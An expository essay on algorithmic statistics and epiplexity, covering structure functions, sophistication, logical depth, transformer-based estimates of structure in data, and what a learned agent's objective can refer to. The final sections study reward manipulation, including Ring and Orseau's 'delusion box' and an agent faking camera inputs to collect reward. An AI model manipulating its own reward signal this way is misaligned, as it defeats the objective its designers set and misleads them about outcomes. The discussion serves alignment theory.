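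Most ways of producing data almost never yield a non-stochastic string. A random draw from a simple distribution P is almost certainly stochastic, because large deficiencies are rare. Applying a short total program F to a stochastic string x gives another stochastic string, because if P is a good model of x, then the distribution of F's outputs on draws from P is a good model of F(x). But a program that fails to halt on some inputs can turn a stochastic string into a non-stochastic one. The universal machine does this whenever it runs the shortest program for a non-stochastic string, since shortest programs are always stochastic.

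Vereshchagin and Shen prove, using an idea of Levin's, that a random process has no appreciable probability of producing non-stochastic strings in this way. They first use standard descriptions to show that, for every i, an n-bit string either has a model of about i bits that fits it to within O(log n), or contains at least about i bits of information about Ω_n. As with the recording, this is because a string whose portion takes many bits to describe must come late in the list.

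They then show that a random process is unlikely to output much information about any fixed string u. The universal prior m(x) is about 2^(−K(x)). Let m(x|u) be the corresponding probability when the machine also has u as an input. If having u shortens the description of x by at least d bits, then m(x) ≤ 2^(−d) · m(x|u). The values of m(x|u) for all strings x add up to at most 1, so the strings that u shortens by at least d bits have a total prior probability of at most 2^(−d). Taking Ω_n as u gives

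the sum of m(x) over all n-bit strings x that are not (α, O(log n))-stochastic ≤ 2^(−α + O(log n))

The same bound holds, up to a factor of about 2^K, for any process that a computer can simulate with a K-bit program. The factor is needed because the universal prior can assign the data a probability about 2^K times smaller than the process does. If the program is very long, as in a detailed simulation of an orchestra, this bound alone does not rule out large minimal models.

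### Flat curves in nature

*On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (Epstein, 2024) cites a bound from earlier work that closes that gap. If a program q computes a distribution, the probability that a draw from it contains over m bits more information about the halting problem than q does is at most about 2^(−m). The length of q no longer matters, only how much information q contains about halting.

Epstein also shows that, up to logarithmic terms, the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic of x is at most the information x contains about the halting problem. If x contains almost no such information, the structure function reaches the sufficiency line almost at once and then follows it. Epstein calls such a curve flat because its height above the line is close to zero nearly everywhere.

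To apply this to nature, Epstein relies on Levin's Independence Postulate. According to the postulate, if an n-bit mathematical statement defines one sequence and k bits of instructions are enough to locate another in the physical world, the two have at most about k + n bits of information in common. The sequence that records which programs halt has a short definition, so no file that is easy to locate can contain much information about it. Epstein concludes that algorithmic statistics doesn't study strings in the physical world.

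The postulate is an assumption about physics, and Epstein points out that it conflicts with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Under that interpretation, measuring the spins of a million electrons creates, among others, a world in which the results match a long stretch of Ω, and short instructions are enough to find them there. But much of the conclusion holds without the postulate. If a program that contains no information about halting could simulate the process that produced a file, including its random events, the file almost certainly has a flat curve.

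Epstein also applies Karl Popper's criterion that evidence must be able to contradict a scientific theory. Meteorology, unlike astrology, rules out a tropical storm and snowfall in New York within the same hour. The class of all finite sets is like astrology in this respect, since it contains a simple model with a near-optimal code for every string that lacks information about halting. No realistic data could count against this class, so we learn nothing about a particular string from the class's success in compressing it.

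These results undermine the claim that sophistication measures real-world structure. A digitized symphony and a log of fair coin tosses both have a sophistication of about 0, up to O(log n), if simulable processes produced them. Nobody could prove that a particular file has much higher sophistication, because sophistication is never much greater than complexity, so Chaitin's limit on proofs of high complexity also applies to sophistication. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), that limit is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines, whereas frontier AI models have encoded terabytes of information. Epstein instead interprets the structure function as characterizing strings whose shortest programs take an astronomically long time to run.

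### Whether structure has an objective measure

In *Two Problems for Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) had already challenged the measures that grew out of the structure function, all of which they call sophistication. They argue that two fundamental problems make many of these measures unsound, and that it may be impossible to quantify structure objectively. In the slides for their talk, *The problem of Sophistication*, they expect such a measure to count only structural information, to have no upper limit, and to change little when the universal machine changes. Kolmogorov complexity meets the last condition.

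One problem is underfitting, where too much information ends up in the noise part. Most definitions allow only total functions as models, to exclude the universal machine. Bloem and colleagues get around this restriction with a function that runs its input p as a program on the universal machine but stops after A(p) steps. A is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the limit affects only extremely long computations. The time-limited function is total, has a short description, and turns the shortest program for any normal string into that string. It is therefore a model of constant size, and the combined length of the model and its input is near-optimal. Bloem and colleagues show that on some universal machines, this model determines the sophistication of every normal string. The dialogue and plot twists of a film would then count as noise, which agrees with Epstein's result about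 flat curves.

The other main problem is overfitting, which arises because a model counts as adequate if its total code length is within a fixed tolerance of K(x). Changing the universal machine changes each model's complexity by at most a constant, but this can make an adequate model inadequate. Bloem and colleagues show that some machines add a penalty of any chosen constant to every model except the single-element set {x}. If the penalty exceeds the tolerance, only {x} is adequate, and the sophistication of x equals K(x). For the coin log, the sophistication could be near 0 or 505 bits, depending on the machine.

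Some definitions have a further defect. They measure a model by taking the shortest program for x and counting the bits at its start that name a machine, but a universal machine may use very inefficient names, such as long runs of zeros. Bloem and colleagues describe a universal machine on which a model that normally takes 400 bits would need more storage than the observable universe contains. Kolmogorov complexity is hardly affected, because programs can begin by naming a more efficient universal machine. Measuring a model by K(f), as Vitányi does, therefore avoids the defect.

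The overfitting problem arises only if the tolerance stays constant as strings get longer. A tolerance proportional to log n eventually exceeds any constant penalty, and the structure function is the same on every machine to within that tolerance. The curve as a whole is therefore nearly as objective as K(x). The point where it meets the sufficiency line is much less stable, because the curve can stay just above the line for a long way before touching it. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) proves that, for some strings, raising the tolerance from c to c plus a multiple of log c lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length.

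This instability also weakens a possible counterexample to the result about Ω. According to *m-sophistication* (2010), minimal sufficient statistics contain substantial information that isn't about halting. But if a slightly larger tolerance selects a completely different statistic, that information is hard to regard as the structure of the data.

Coarse sophistication adds the excess code length to each model's complexity as a penalty and takes the smallest sum, so there is no tolerance to choose. The result is stable, but it can leave out nearly all of a string's sophistication. The set of all n-bit strings is always available as a model, so the coarse value can't be much above n − K(x) (*Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, 2020). An antistochastic string with a million bits and a complexity of 990,000 has a sophistication of about 990,000 but a coarse sophistication of at most about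 10,000.

A looser tolerance also makes the underfitting problem worse, because it always admits the time-limited universal machine. Bloem and colleagues are right that these measures miss the structure that interests people, but the main reason is that the curve, which is objective, is flat for realistic data, not that the measures are subjective. Their broader claim, that no definition could separate structure from accident unambiguously, is still unproven. They describe their arguments for it as informal and say they would be happy to be proved wrong.

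### Restricting the class of models

Epstein concludes that separating a string into model and noise requires substantial limits on which models are available and how we encode them. Vereshchagin and Shen examine such limits, mainly using the example of Hamming balls. The Hamming ball with center y and radius r contains all strings that differ from y in at most r places. This class is sensible if the data are a message y sent through an unreliable channel. For the old recording, y would be the clean signal, and the noise part would specify which bits the scratches changed. An early portion of the list of simple strings is generally not a Hamming ball, so it is no longer available as a model, and the music is then described in the model part, where an objective can refer to it.

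For such a restricted class of models, a short two-part code still guarantees a good fit, and curves of every permitted shape still occur. But the proof places the curve of an n-bit string only to within O(√(n log n)) bits. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 4,500 bits for a string of a million bits, compared with 20 for unrestricted models.

Restricting the class also means missing any structure that its models can't express. To show how much can be missed, Vereshchagin and Shen fix a radius and let V be the number of strings in a Hamming ball of that radius. They then take a set E of about 2^n/V strings, scattered so widely that no such ball contains more than n of them. An exhaustive search can find such a set, so E is simple, and it is an excellent model for a random member x. But any ball of that radius containing x has at most n members of E in it, so it nearly identifies x and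 must be about as complex as x. So x has no good simple model among Hamming balls, and the gap between its restricted and unrestricted curves grows in proportion to n.

Epstein doubts that even restricted curves describe real data. The proof that these curves can have any shape constructs x from the desired shape with the help of the halting sequence. If the shape is simple and x is complex, x therefore contains a lot of information about halting and shouldn't occur in nature. Epstein grants that many other strings might have the same curve. The scattered set E provides some. Because E can in principle be computed, a member picked at random almost certainly contains little information about halting, yet its restricted curve is far from flat.

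A restricted class can also fail on simple data, so its successes are informative. Epstein's example is the class of Markov chains, in which the probability of each bit depends only on a fixed number of preceding bits. Some very short programs generate sequences in which every block of bits occurs about as often as it would in fair coin tosses. Markov chains can't exploit the regularity in such a sequence, so their codes remain much longer than its shortest description. Someone who chooses this class accepts that it will treat such regularities as noise.

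### Strong models

Vereshchagin and Shen also consider a condition that doesn't fix the class of models in advance. A set A is a strong model of x if a short total program, one that halts on every input, computes A from x. Equivalently, up to small errors, some simple rule sorts strings into non-overlapping groups and A is the group containing x. For example, if x consists of a header followed by random bits, the set of all strings of the same length with that header is a strong model, since a program can read the header of any string. A short program can also compute any standard description of x from x, but that program may not be total.

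For some strings, this condition separates natural models from standard descriptions. Vereshchagin and Shen present a theorem by Milovanov about certain strings of length 4k. Each has a strong model with a model part of about k bits and a noise part of about 2k bits, but every standard description from a simple listing procedure either isn't strong or divides the bits very differently between model and noise. Strong models also let us remove noise in stages. If A is a strong minimal sufficient statistic for x, a short total program can compute A from any other sufficient statistic for x, without access to x.

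Requiring strong models can rule out the best explanation of a string, because some strings have good models but no good strong ones. Vereshchagin and Shen call these strings strange. One such string has 900,000 bits and a complexity of about 600,000, and it has a model that takes 300,000 bits to describe and leaves 300,000 bits of noise. But if we accept only models that a total program of up to 300,000 bits can compute from the string, every accepted model exceeds one of those two figures by about 300,000 bits.

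The condition also doesn't help when the curve is flat. Any model with a short description is strong, because a short program can ignore its input and print the model. The early portion of the list therefore counts as strong, even though it leaves all the music in the noise part.

### Effective complexity

Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed measuring the information in an object's regularities, which they called its effective complexity, and left the modeler to decide which regularities count. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) defined this precisely in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*. They proved that incompressible strings are effectively simple and that some strings have an effective complexity close to their length. They also proved that any string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold has an astronomically large logical depth, which is roughly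 the time that near-shortest programs take to produce it. Without the modeler's choice, effective complexity therefore has the same problem as sophistication, because only these extremely deep strings have high values.

One way to make the choice is coarse-graining, which means replacing an exact state with a blurred version and measuring the complexity of that version. *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, discusses this for milk mixing into a cup of coffee. The contents look simple before and after mixing, but complicated in between. Aaronson first tried to capture this pattern with sophistication, but accepts that the ordinary Kolmogorov complexity of the blurred state should also rise and then fall, and that this is probably easier to prove.

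Under effective complexity, the best model depends on how the modeler blurs the data. If a modeler divides the coin log into blocks of 100 tosses and keeps only the approximate share of heads in each, the coin's bias remains visible and the result of toss 317 is lost. A modeler with a bet on toss 317 could keep that result and blur everything else. To use effective complexity for an agent's world model, a designer would therefore have to decide which features of the world matter before looking for the best model, because the compression criterion does not determine them.

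## Structure as seen with limited computation

Suppose a computer simulates a million tosses of a fair coin with a pseudorandom generator, a fixed procedure that stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. The log of these tosses has low Kolmogorov complexity, because a program of perhaps a few thousand bits, containing the generator's code and the seed, can print it. Someone with unlimited time could find the seed by trying all 2^256 possibilities, but an observer with an ordinary computer can't. This observer will find no way to compress the log or predict the next toss, so all million bits are noise to them. The structure function and sophistication put no limit on how long a program may run, so they don't describe this observer's situation.

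In cryptography, let G be a procedure that turns k random bits into n bits. A test reads an n-bit string and accepts or rejects it. Its advantage is the difference between its chance of accepting an output of G and its chance of accepting n fair coin tosses. G is a pseudorandom generator if, for every test that runs in polynomial time (within some fixed power of k steps), the advantage shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every c as k grows. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that this is equivalent to requiring that no polynomial-time predictor guess the next bit of the output noticeably better than chance.

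Pseudorandom generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography depends on them. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues give the pseudorandom generator in the software library JAX as an everyday example. It produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

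### Logical depth

In the 1980s, Charles Bennett proposed using computing time to measure hidden regularity. Vereshchagin and Shen quote his example of a table that gives the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner the work of calculating each day's positions. Bennett said the value of such a message lies in its "buried redundancy", the parts a reader could have worked out, but only with great effort.

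He first considered defining the depth of a string as the running time of its shortest program. This is unstable, because a program one bit longer may run far faster. His next version therefore added a significance level s and defined the depth of x as the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest one. In his final version, the depth is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and cannot itself be compressed by more than s bits. A string of random coin tosses is shallow, because "print x" is close to its shortest program and runs quickly, and a string of zeros is shallow too.

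The significance level s doesn't completely remove the instability. *On the logical depth function* (2013) proves that for some infinite sequence of strings, changing s by one changes the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function.

Logical depth also does not explain why the simulated tosses look random. The generator produces them quickly from the seed, so the log is shallow. Depth measures how long a short program takes to produce the data, but the observer has to find the program from the data.

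### The structure function as a trade-off with time

Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. In his first paper on complexity, Kolmogorov announced a study of how this length depends on t, but never published it. Vereshchagin and Shen carry out part of this study with a theorem and connect it to the structure function.

The theorem measures time on an unusual scale. Let B(i) be the largest whole number with complexity at most i. These are known as busy beaver numbers, and they grow faster than any computable function. For a string x of length n,

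K^{B(i)}(x) = i + h_x(i), up to O(log n) in both i and the value

The height of the structure function above the sufficiency line at i is therefore the number of extra program bits needed to print x within B(i) steps.

To see why, suppose that x has a model A with i bits in the model part and j bits in the noise part. Every member of A then has a program of about i + j bits. Someone who knows A can run all programs of that length until every member has appeared, and count the steps. This count can be computed from A and about log n extra bits, so its complexity is at most about i. The count therefore can't exceed B(i) by more than the theorem allows.

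Conversely, suppose a program of i + j bits prints x within B(i) steps. At most about 2^(i+j) strings have such programs. No algorithm computes B(i), but we can run all programs of up to i bits in parallel and use the largest number printed so far as an estimate. The estimate rises at most about 2^i times, and each rise adds a batch of strings that programs of i + j bits print within the new time limit. If we cut the batches into blocks of at most 2^j strings, there are about 2^i blocks, so naming the one that contains x takes about i bits. This block is a model of x with about i bits in the model part and j in the noise part.

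On the busy-beaver scale, n steps and 2^n steps are practically the same, because 2^(B(i)) is at most B(i + c) for some constant c. A flat curve therefore means only that some near-shortest program finishes in a time that is short on this scale, which may still be longer than the age of the universe. *Algorithmic statistics revisited* (2015) uses the word "deep" for the structure that does appear in the curve, and describes it as visible only to an observer with great computing power. Finding structure in ordinary recordings requires a time limit that real computers could meet.

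### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues show that adding a time limit to the definition of sophistication does not fix it. The construction that Bloem and colleagues used against ordinary sophistication also works here, with a much shorter time limit. An adequate model of every string is an interpreter that runs its input as a program and stops it when time runs out, so no string's time-limited sophistication exceeds a fixed constant.

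Finzi and colleagues instead define a model as a program P that can, within T(n) steps, draw a random n-bit string from its distribution and, within the same limit, compute the probability P(x) of any given string x. The interpreter produces samples quickly when fed random inputs, but it fails the second requirement because computing the probability of x would mean adding up the probabilities of all the inputs that produce x.

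They also replace the single string with a random variable X, which stands for a source of data. Let P* be the program that minimizes

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

over all models that run within the time limit, where |P| is the length of P in bits and E is the average over X. If several programs tie, P* is the shortest. Then

S_T(X) = |P*| is the epiplexity of X

H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)] is its time-bounded entropy

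Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy are the lengths of the model part and the noise part, respectively, in the best two-part code that an observer with time budget T can use. For n fair coin tosses, the uniform distribution is the best model, so the epiplexity is a small constant and the time-bounded entropy is about n bits. If the string is 0101… or 1010… with equal probability, both quantities are small. A larger budget never increases their sum, but it can move bits in either direction between the two parts.

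The average over X is essential. If X always equals one particular log of simulated tosses, the best model is a program that contains the seed and prints the log, so the whole description is in the model part. The definition counts the length of a program but not the effort of finding it. Such a model is ruled out only when X ranges over the outputs of many seeds, because no short program can contain all the seeds. Epiplexity is therefore a property of a source, unlike the structure function, which is defined for a single string.

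### Why pseudorandom output is all noise

Let U_k be k fair tosses, used as the seed of a generator G with n bits of output. For observers limited to polynomial time, Finzi and colleagues prove that

n − 2 − nε(k) < H_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ n + c

S_Poly(G(U_k)) ≤ c + nε(k)

where c stands for a constant. Since ε(k) shrinks so fast, nε(k) soon becomes negligible.

The proof turns any good model into a test that would break the generator. A fast model P saves at least t bits on an n-bit string if it gives that string a probability of 2^(−(n−t)) or more. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 2^(n−t) strings meet this threshold, and n fair tosses produce one of them with probability at most 2^(−t). P computes probabilities quickly, so checking a string against the threshold is also quick, which makes the check one of the tests that G must withstand. An output of G therefore meets the threshold with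 probability at most 2^(−t) + ε(k).

Adding up these chances for t = 1 to n gives an expected saving of at most 1 + nε(k) bits, plus up to one bit for rounding. This limit holds for every fast model, which proves the lower bound on the noise part. The uniform distribution achieves a total of n + c bits, so almost nothing is left for the model part.

The simulated tosses have a Shannon entropy of only 256 bits, because only the seed is random. But a fast observer's best model has constant length and leaves about a million bits as noise. An objective that takes only this model as input can't refer to the seed, even though the seed determines every toss.

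### How much structure the theory guarantees

Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, some sources of n-bit strings have high epiplexity, at least a constant times log n.

The construction uses a function F_K with a secret key K of m bits, whose outputs look random to any fast observer without the key. The source draws a random x of m bits and outputs x together with F_K(x). A model that contains the key takes about m bits and leaves about m bits of noise for x. Any single model without the key can do as well for only a negligible fraction of keys, since otherwise it would break the function's security. There are fewer than 2^(s+1) programs of at most s bits, so if s is small enough, there is some key for which they all fail. The best model for that key must be longer than s bits.

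The theorem is weak because s has to be small. "Negligible" means only that the fraction shrinks faster than every power of m, so the number of programs can't grow faster than a power of m, and s can't grow faster than a multiple of log m. The theorem therefore guarantees only about log m bits of epiplexity for the source, though the true value could be anywhere from there up to about m bits. Algorithmic statistics usually ignores amounts as small as log m as error. The proof also doesn't identify the key. The same counting would rule out much longer models if fast attacks succeeded only with exponentially small probability, but that is a stronger assumption.

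Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that logarithmic growth is very modest compared with what they measure in natural data. The evidence that text or images contain large amounts of structure therefore comes from experiments.

### Estimating epiplexity from training runs

Nobody can search all programs for the best model, so Finzi and colleagues use transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Storing a trained network's weights directly would overstate its information content, especially for a large network trained on little data, so they encode the training process that produced the weights, in one of two ways.

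Prequential coding works through the training data in order. At each step, the current network assigns probabilities to the next piece of data Z_i, the code spends log 1/P_i(Z_i) bits on it, and the network then trains on it. A decoder can repeat the same steps and end up with the same network. The total number of bits is the area under the loss curve, which plots the cost per token as training goes on (a token is a small unit of data, such as a character or a pixel value). This total covers both the network and its training data. To isolate the network, Finzi and colleagues subtract the cost of the same data under the final network P_M:

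|P_preq| ≈ the sum over i of [log 1/P_i(Z_i) − log 1/P_M(Z_i)]

The estimate is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. If the loss falls steadily from 4 bits per token to 2 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the region is a triangle with an area of one million bits, however long training continues. On random data the loss never falls, and on simple data it falls almost at once, so both give small estimates.

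The method isn't rigorous. Each of the two totals may exceed the corresponding true complexity, so their difference may be too high or too low. A program of the estimated length also might not run within the time limit.

Requential coding avoids both problems by using two networks, a teacher trained on real data and a student whose description is the code. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, set out the method in full. Each training step goes as follows:

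1. The student generates candidate batches of data from its own distribution, using a pseudorandom generator with a seed that the decoder also has.
2. The teacher accepts one candidate, by a rule that makes the accepted batch a typical sample from the teacher's distribution.
3. The code records the number of the accepted candidate.
4. The student trains on that batch.

A decoder can rebuild the student from the recorded numbers alone. Each step takes about KL(teacher ‖ student) bits, the average number of extra bits needed to code the teacher's samples with the student's probabilities. The estimate is the sum over all steps. Where the two networks agree, one of the first few candidates is enough, so the step takes close to zero bits even if the data are highly random. The total therefore depends on what the student still has to learn and not on the random details of a particular dataset.

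With either method, Finzi and colleagues vary the network's size and the amount of training data to find the shortest two-part code within a computing budget that covers both training and use. The prequential estimate of the model part is usually several times larger than the requential one, but the two correlate well, especially among similar datasets.

Even the rigorous code gives an imperfect estimate of epiplexity. A program other than a trained transformer might give a shorter total description, and the model part of that description could be longer or shorter, so the estimate could be too low or too high. Qiu and colleagues add that the code never shrinks when a network forgets, so something learned early and lost later still counts as structure.

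### Simple rules with different amounts of structure

One set of experiments uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that are 0 or 1, with a rule that determines a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. There are eight possible neighborhoods and therefore 2^8 = 256 rules, each of which takes eight bits to specify. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from its initial state. They estimated the model and noise parts for 100 million tokens of final states.

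| Rule | Behavior | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Makes no progress | Near maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Kolmogorov complexity can't distinguish these cases, because a short program computes the final states from the initial ones under any of the three rules. The differences appear only because the networks can't learn to run every rule for 48 steps within their budget.

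In another experiment, a network has to infer information that the program generating the data already has. Each example starts with a table of the probabilities of eight symbols given the previous symbol, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols generated from the table. The researchers hid part of the table. With nothing hidden, the network only needs to look up probabilities, and with everything hidden, it only needs to estimate them from the sequence so far. Epiplexity was higher between these extremes, where the best predictions required both methods. The program never estimates anything, so the part of the network's model that does the estimating has no counterpart in the program. Finzi and colleagues compare the network's task to reading a murder mystery, whose author can choose the culprit first and never has to solve the case.

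### The order of the data

Shannon entropy and, up to small errors, Kolmogorov complexity don't depend on which half of the data comes first, but time-bounded entropy does. Let X be n fair tosses and Y = f(X), where f is a one-way function that rearranges the n-bit strings. Predicting X and then Y takes about n bits, because Y is quick to compute from X. Predicting Y first also takes about n bits, but X is then hard to recover. Finzi and colleagues prove that the second order takes more than c log n extra bits for every constant c, once n is large enough. They also trained transformers on eight steps of rule 30, which many suspect is hard to run backwards. The networks reached the theoretical minimum loss in the forward direction but not in reverse.

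They then tested the effect of order on real data, using chess games from Lichess. One version gives the moves of each game followed by the final position, which the network can work out from the moves. The other gives the final position first, so the network has to predict moves that lead to it. They trained networks of 1 million to 160 million parameters, using 5 billion tokens for the teachers. The reversed order had higher time-bounded entropy and, at larger budgets, higher epiplexity. At small budgets the difference disappeared, perhaps because the networks learned only surface statistics that both versions share.

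The extra structure helped on one of two later tasks. After further training on 50,000 examples, a 10-million-parameter network first trained on the reversed order was much better at judging which side was ahead in a position than one first trained on the other order. On chess puzzles, the two orders led to about the same accuracy. A comparison of one pair of datasets is only weak evidence that epiplexity predicts how well learning transfers.

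### Text and images

Finzi and colleagues also compared 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small grayscale images, with a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. The images had the most total information but the lowest epiplexity, and over 99% of their information was noise, such as the exact values of pixels. An objective stated in terms of a model trained on these images could refer to the regularities the model had found, but not to most of the detail in any one image.

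For larger datasets, they extrapolated from published scaling laws, which describe how a network's loss falls as the network and its training data grow. With unlimited computation, the prequential estimate for a dataset of D tokens approaches

S = (β / (1 − β)) · D_0^β · D^(1−β)

where D_0 and β describe how the loss falls with more data. For a trillion tokens, their constants for text give about 90 billion bits of structure, or 11 gigabytes, and about 2.7 trillion bits of noise. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the same calculation gives about 5 billion bits of structure and 3.3 trillion of noise. Structure therefore makes up about 3% of the text and 0.15% of the images. These figures depend on scaling laws continuing to hold far beyond the runs that produced them, and on the less rigorous of the two estimators.

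Later measurements by Qiu and colleagues support the ranking. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens from each source and found little structure in random strings and trivially repeating ones, a substantial amount in images, and the most in text. The prequential code also encodes the data, and its length was similar for random strings, images and text.

### Whether more structure is more useful

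A high epiplexity means that a network has learned a lot, but not that it has learned anything relevant to a given task, as Finzi and colleagues note. They also reanalyzed earlier work on an algorithm that selects training data by favoring sources on which the loss is falling fastest. In runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 125 billion tokens, the algorithm had improved results on later tasks, and the reanalysis found that it had also raised epiplexity. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) builds on this finding. It proposes two estimators that use the current training loss in place of the final loss, so that a system can choose or generate data to maximize structure during training.

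*Compositional Objectives* (2026) examines another approximation, designed to serve directly as a training objective. It finds that, with the overall scale fixed, this objective rewards spreading variation more evenly across the directions of the network's internal representation. It concludes that a criterion for extracting structure doesn't necessarily make that structure useful, and adds a more explicit objective for how the observer explains the whole.

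*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) avoids the problem by specifying the relevant structure in advance. It keeps the version with limited computation, but adds a second quantity under the same name, the mutual information between an agent's internal state and a variable that describes its environment. The benchmark's designer supplies that variable and so, as with effective complexity, has to decide what matters before measuring.

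### Gliders in the Game of Life

Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid, where each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbors. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules fit in a very short program. An observer with enough time can predict the state after k steps by running that program k times, so its model needs no concepts beyond these rules.

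An observer may know the rules but lack the computation to simulate k steps. On a board of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, simulating 400 steps takes 400 million cell updates. But some patterns of cells behave predictably as a unit. A glider, made of five live cells, moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after 400 steps it has moved 100 cells if nothing gets in its way. An observer who recognizes a glider can predict its position without simulating the board. Good predictions for a crowded board also require knowing about static blocks, oscillators, patterns that emit gliders, and what happens when any of these collide. Describing all this takes many more bits than describing the rules, so the bounded observer's model is longer than the program that generated the data.

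Finzi and colleagues define emergence by comparing two observers, one with much less computing time than the other. A system is emergent if both observers need models of about the same length to predict one step, but the difference in length between their models for predicting many steps grows without limit as the system gets larger. They expect the Game of Life to qualify because a larger board has more kinds of pattern to learn, but they haven't proved it.

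Finzi and colleagues' evidence comes from rule 54, which also has gliders. They trained some transformers to predict the state after 64 steps directly, and others to write out intermediate states every four steps, which lets them simulate the rule. With a small compute budget, direct prediction gave the shorter two-part code, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the rule itself and no longer needed the shortcuts. For natural data, Finzi and colleagues expect more computation to reveal more structure at any realistic budget, because no observer could have enough computation to simulate the world from the laws of physics.

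Access to the source code has a similar effect if the observer can run it. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that simulated market data can teach a learner about crises, but that the data's epiplexity can collapse once the learner also has the simulator's code. In the Game of Life, having the rules doesn't help an observer who lacks the time to apply them.

An agent's computing budget therefore affects how a designer should state the objective of protecting gliders. The bounded agent's model may contain gliders as separate objects, in which case the objective can refer to them directly. An agent that simulates every cell has a model containing only cells and a rule, so the designer would have to define a glider in those terms.

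## What an objective can refer to once the model is chosen

An objective is a function, so its designer has to choose its domain, the set of possible inputs. If the agent has a learned model, there are at least four options: the agent's observations, the model part alone, the latent variables inside the model, and a complete simulated history that includes every random event.

In the coin example, suppose the second series also has 1,000 tosses and the screen hides 500 of them. One person wants the agent to care about the coin's bias, another about toss 317 of the first series, and a third about the number of heads among the hidden tosses.

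| Domain | Bias of the coin | Toss 317 | Number of hidden heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Only as the share of heads in the log | Yes, if the agent keeps the log | No |
| Model part alone | Yes, roughly | No | No |
| Latent variables | If the model has a variable for it | If the model has a variable for it | If the model has a variable for it |
| Whole simulated history | If the objective can locate it in the simulation | If the objective can locate it in the simulation | Only in programs that simulate the hidden tosses |

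### Observations

An objective on observations, such as AIXI's total reward, takes the agent's record of actions and percepts as its input. It stays well defined however the agent's beliefs change because, as de Blanc (2011) notes in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, the set of possible percept sequences is the same whichever model the agent adopts. De Blanc still finds the approach unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

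Ring and Orseau formalized such manipulation in 2011 with a "delusion box", which *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) summarizes. Along with each ordinary action, the agent chooses a function d, and when the environment sends an observation o, the agent receives d(o) instead. An agent that maximizes reward can choose a d that always shows the highest reward, 1. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), so the agent prefers the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.8, this threshold is about 83%, and exploration can bring P close to 1.

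Ring and Orseau argue that agents seeking an observed goal or correct predictions would also use the box, but that agents seeking knowledge would not use it consistently. Hibbard points out that these arguments are not complete proofs. In the coin example, an agent rewarded for each head that the camera records could hold a picture of a coin in front of the lens.

An objective defined on histories must also account for hypotheses that stop making predictions, whose probabilities for the possible continuations add up to less than one. If the missing probability is interpreted as a chance of death, the objective must assign values to histories that end. If it is interpreted as ignorance, it can be divided among the possible continuations in any way, and Wyeth and Hutter evaluate each policy by the worst such division.

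In one of their examples, an agent chooses at each step between a safe action with reward 1 and a risky action with reward 2. Each time it takes the risky action, the predictions stop with probability 1/2. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t), so always taking the safe action is worth 1. Always taking the risky action is worth 2/3 if the missing probability means death. If it means ignorance, the agent still gets the lowest possible reward, 1 per step, in the worst case, which raises the value of the risky policy to 4/3.

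Choosing a different universal machine doesn't remove the missing probability. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) proves that every Solomonoff prior loses some probability after every string. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that this loss matches the chance of death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth adds that their work does not address how to write a safe and useful utility function.

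Neither interpretation helps with the hidden tosses, since the missing probability concerns percepts the agent might receive.

### The model part alone

An objective that takes only the set A as input can't distinguish between members of A, so all of the roughly 2^495 logs with 110 heads get the same value. It can rank fair coins above biased ones, or longer series above shorter ones, but it can't rank one order of results above another within A.

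Averaging a payoff over A doesn't recover toss 317, even though 11% of the members of A have a head there. The average is the same whichever member the camera recorded, so it doesn't depend on who won the bet. Computing it also requires a payoff for each member, so the payoff has to be a function of logs.

The agent can manipulate this kind of objective too, because it computes the model from its observations. If the objective favors fair coins, the agent can show the camera equal numbers of pictures of heads and tails.

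### The meaning of the noise part

The model and noise parts together determine the whole log, so an objective that takes both as input can refer to toss 317. But the noise bits have no stable meaning on their own, because they index a list whose order is arbitrary.

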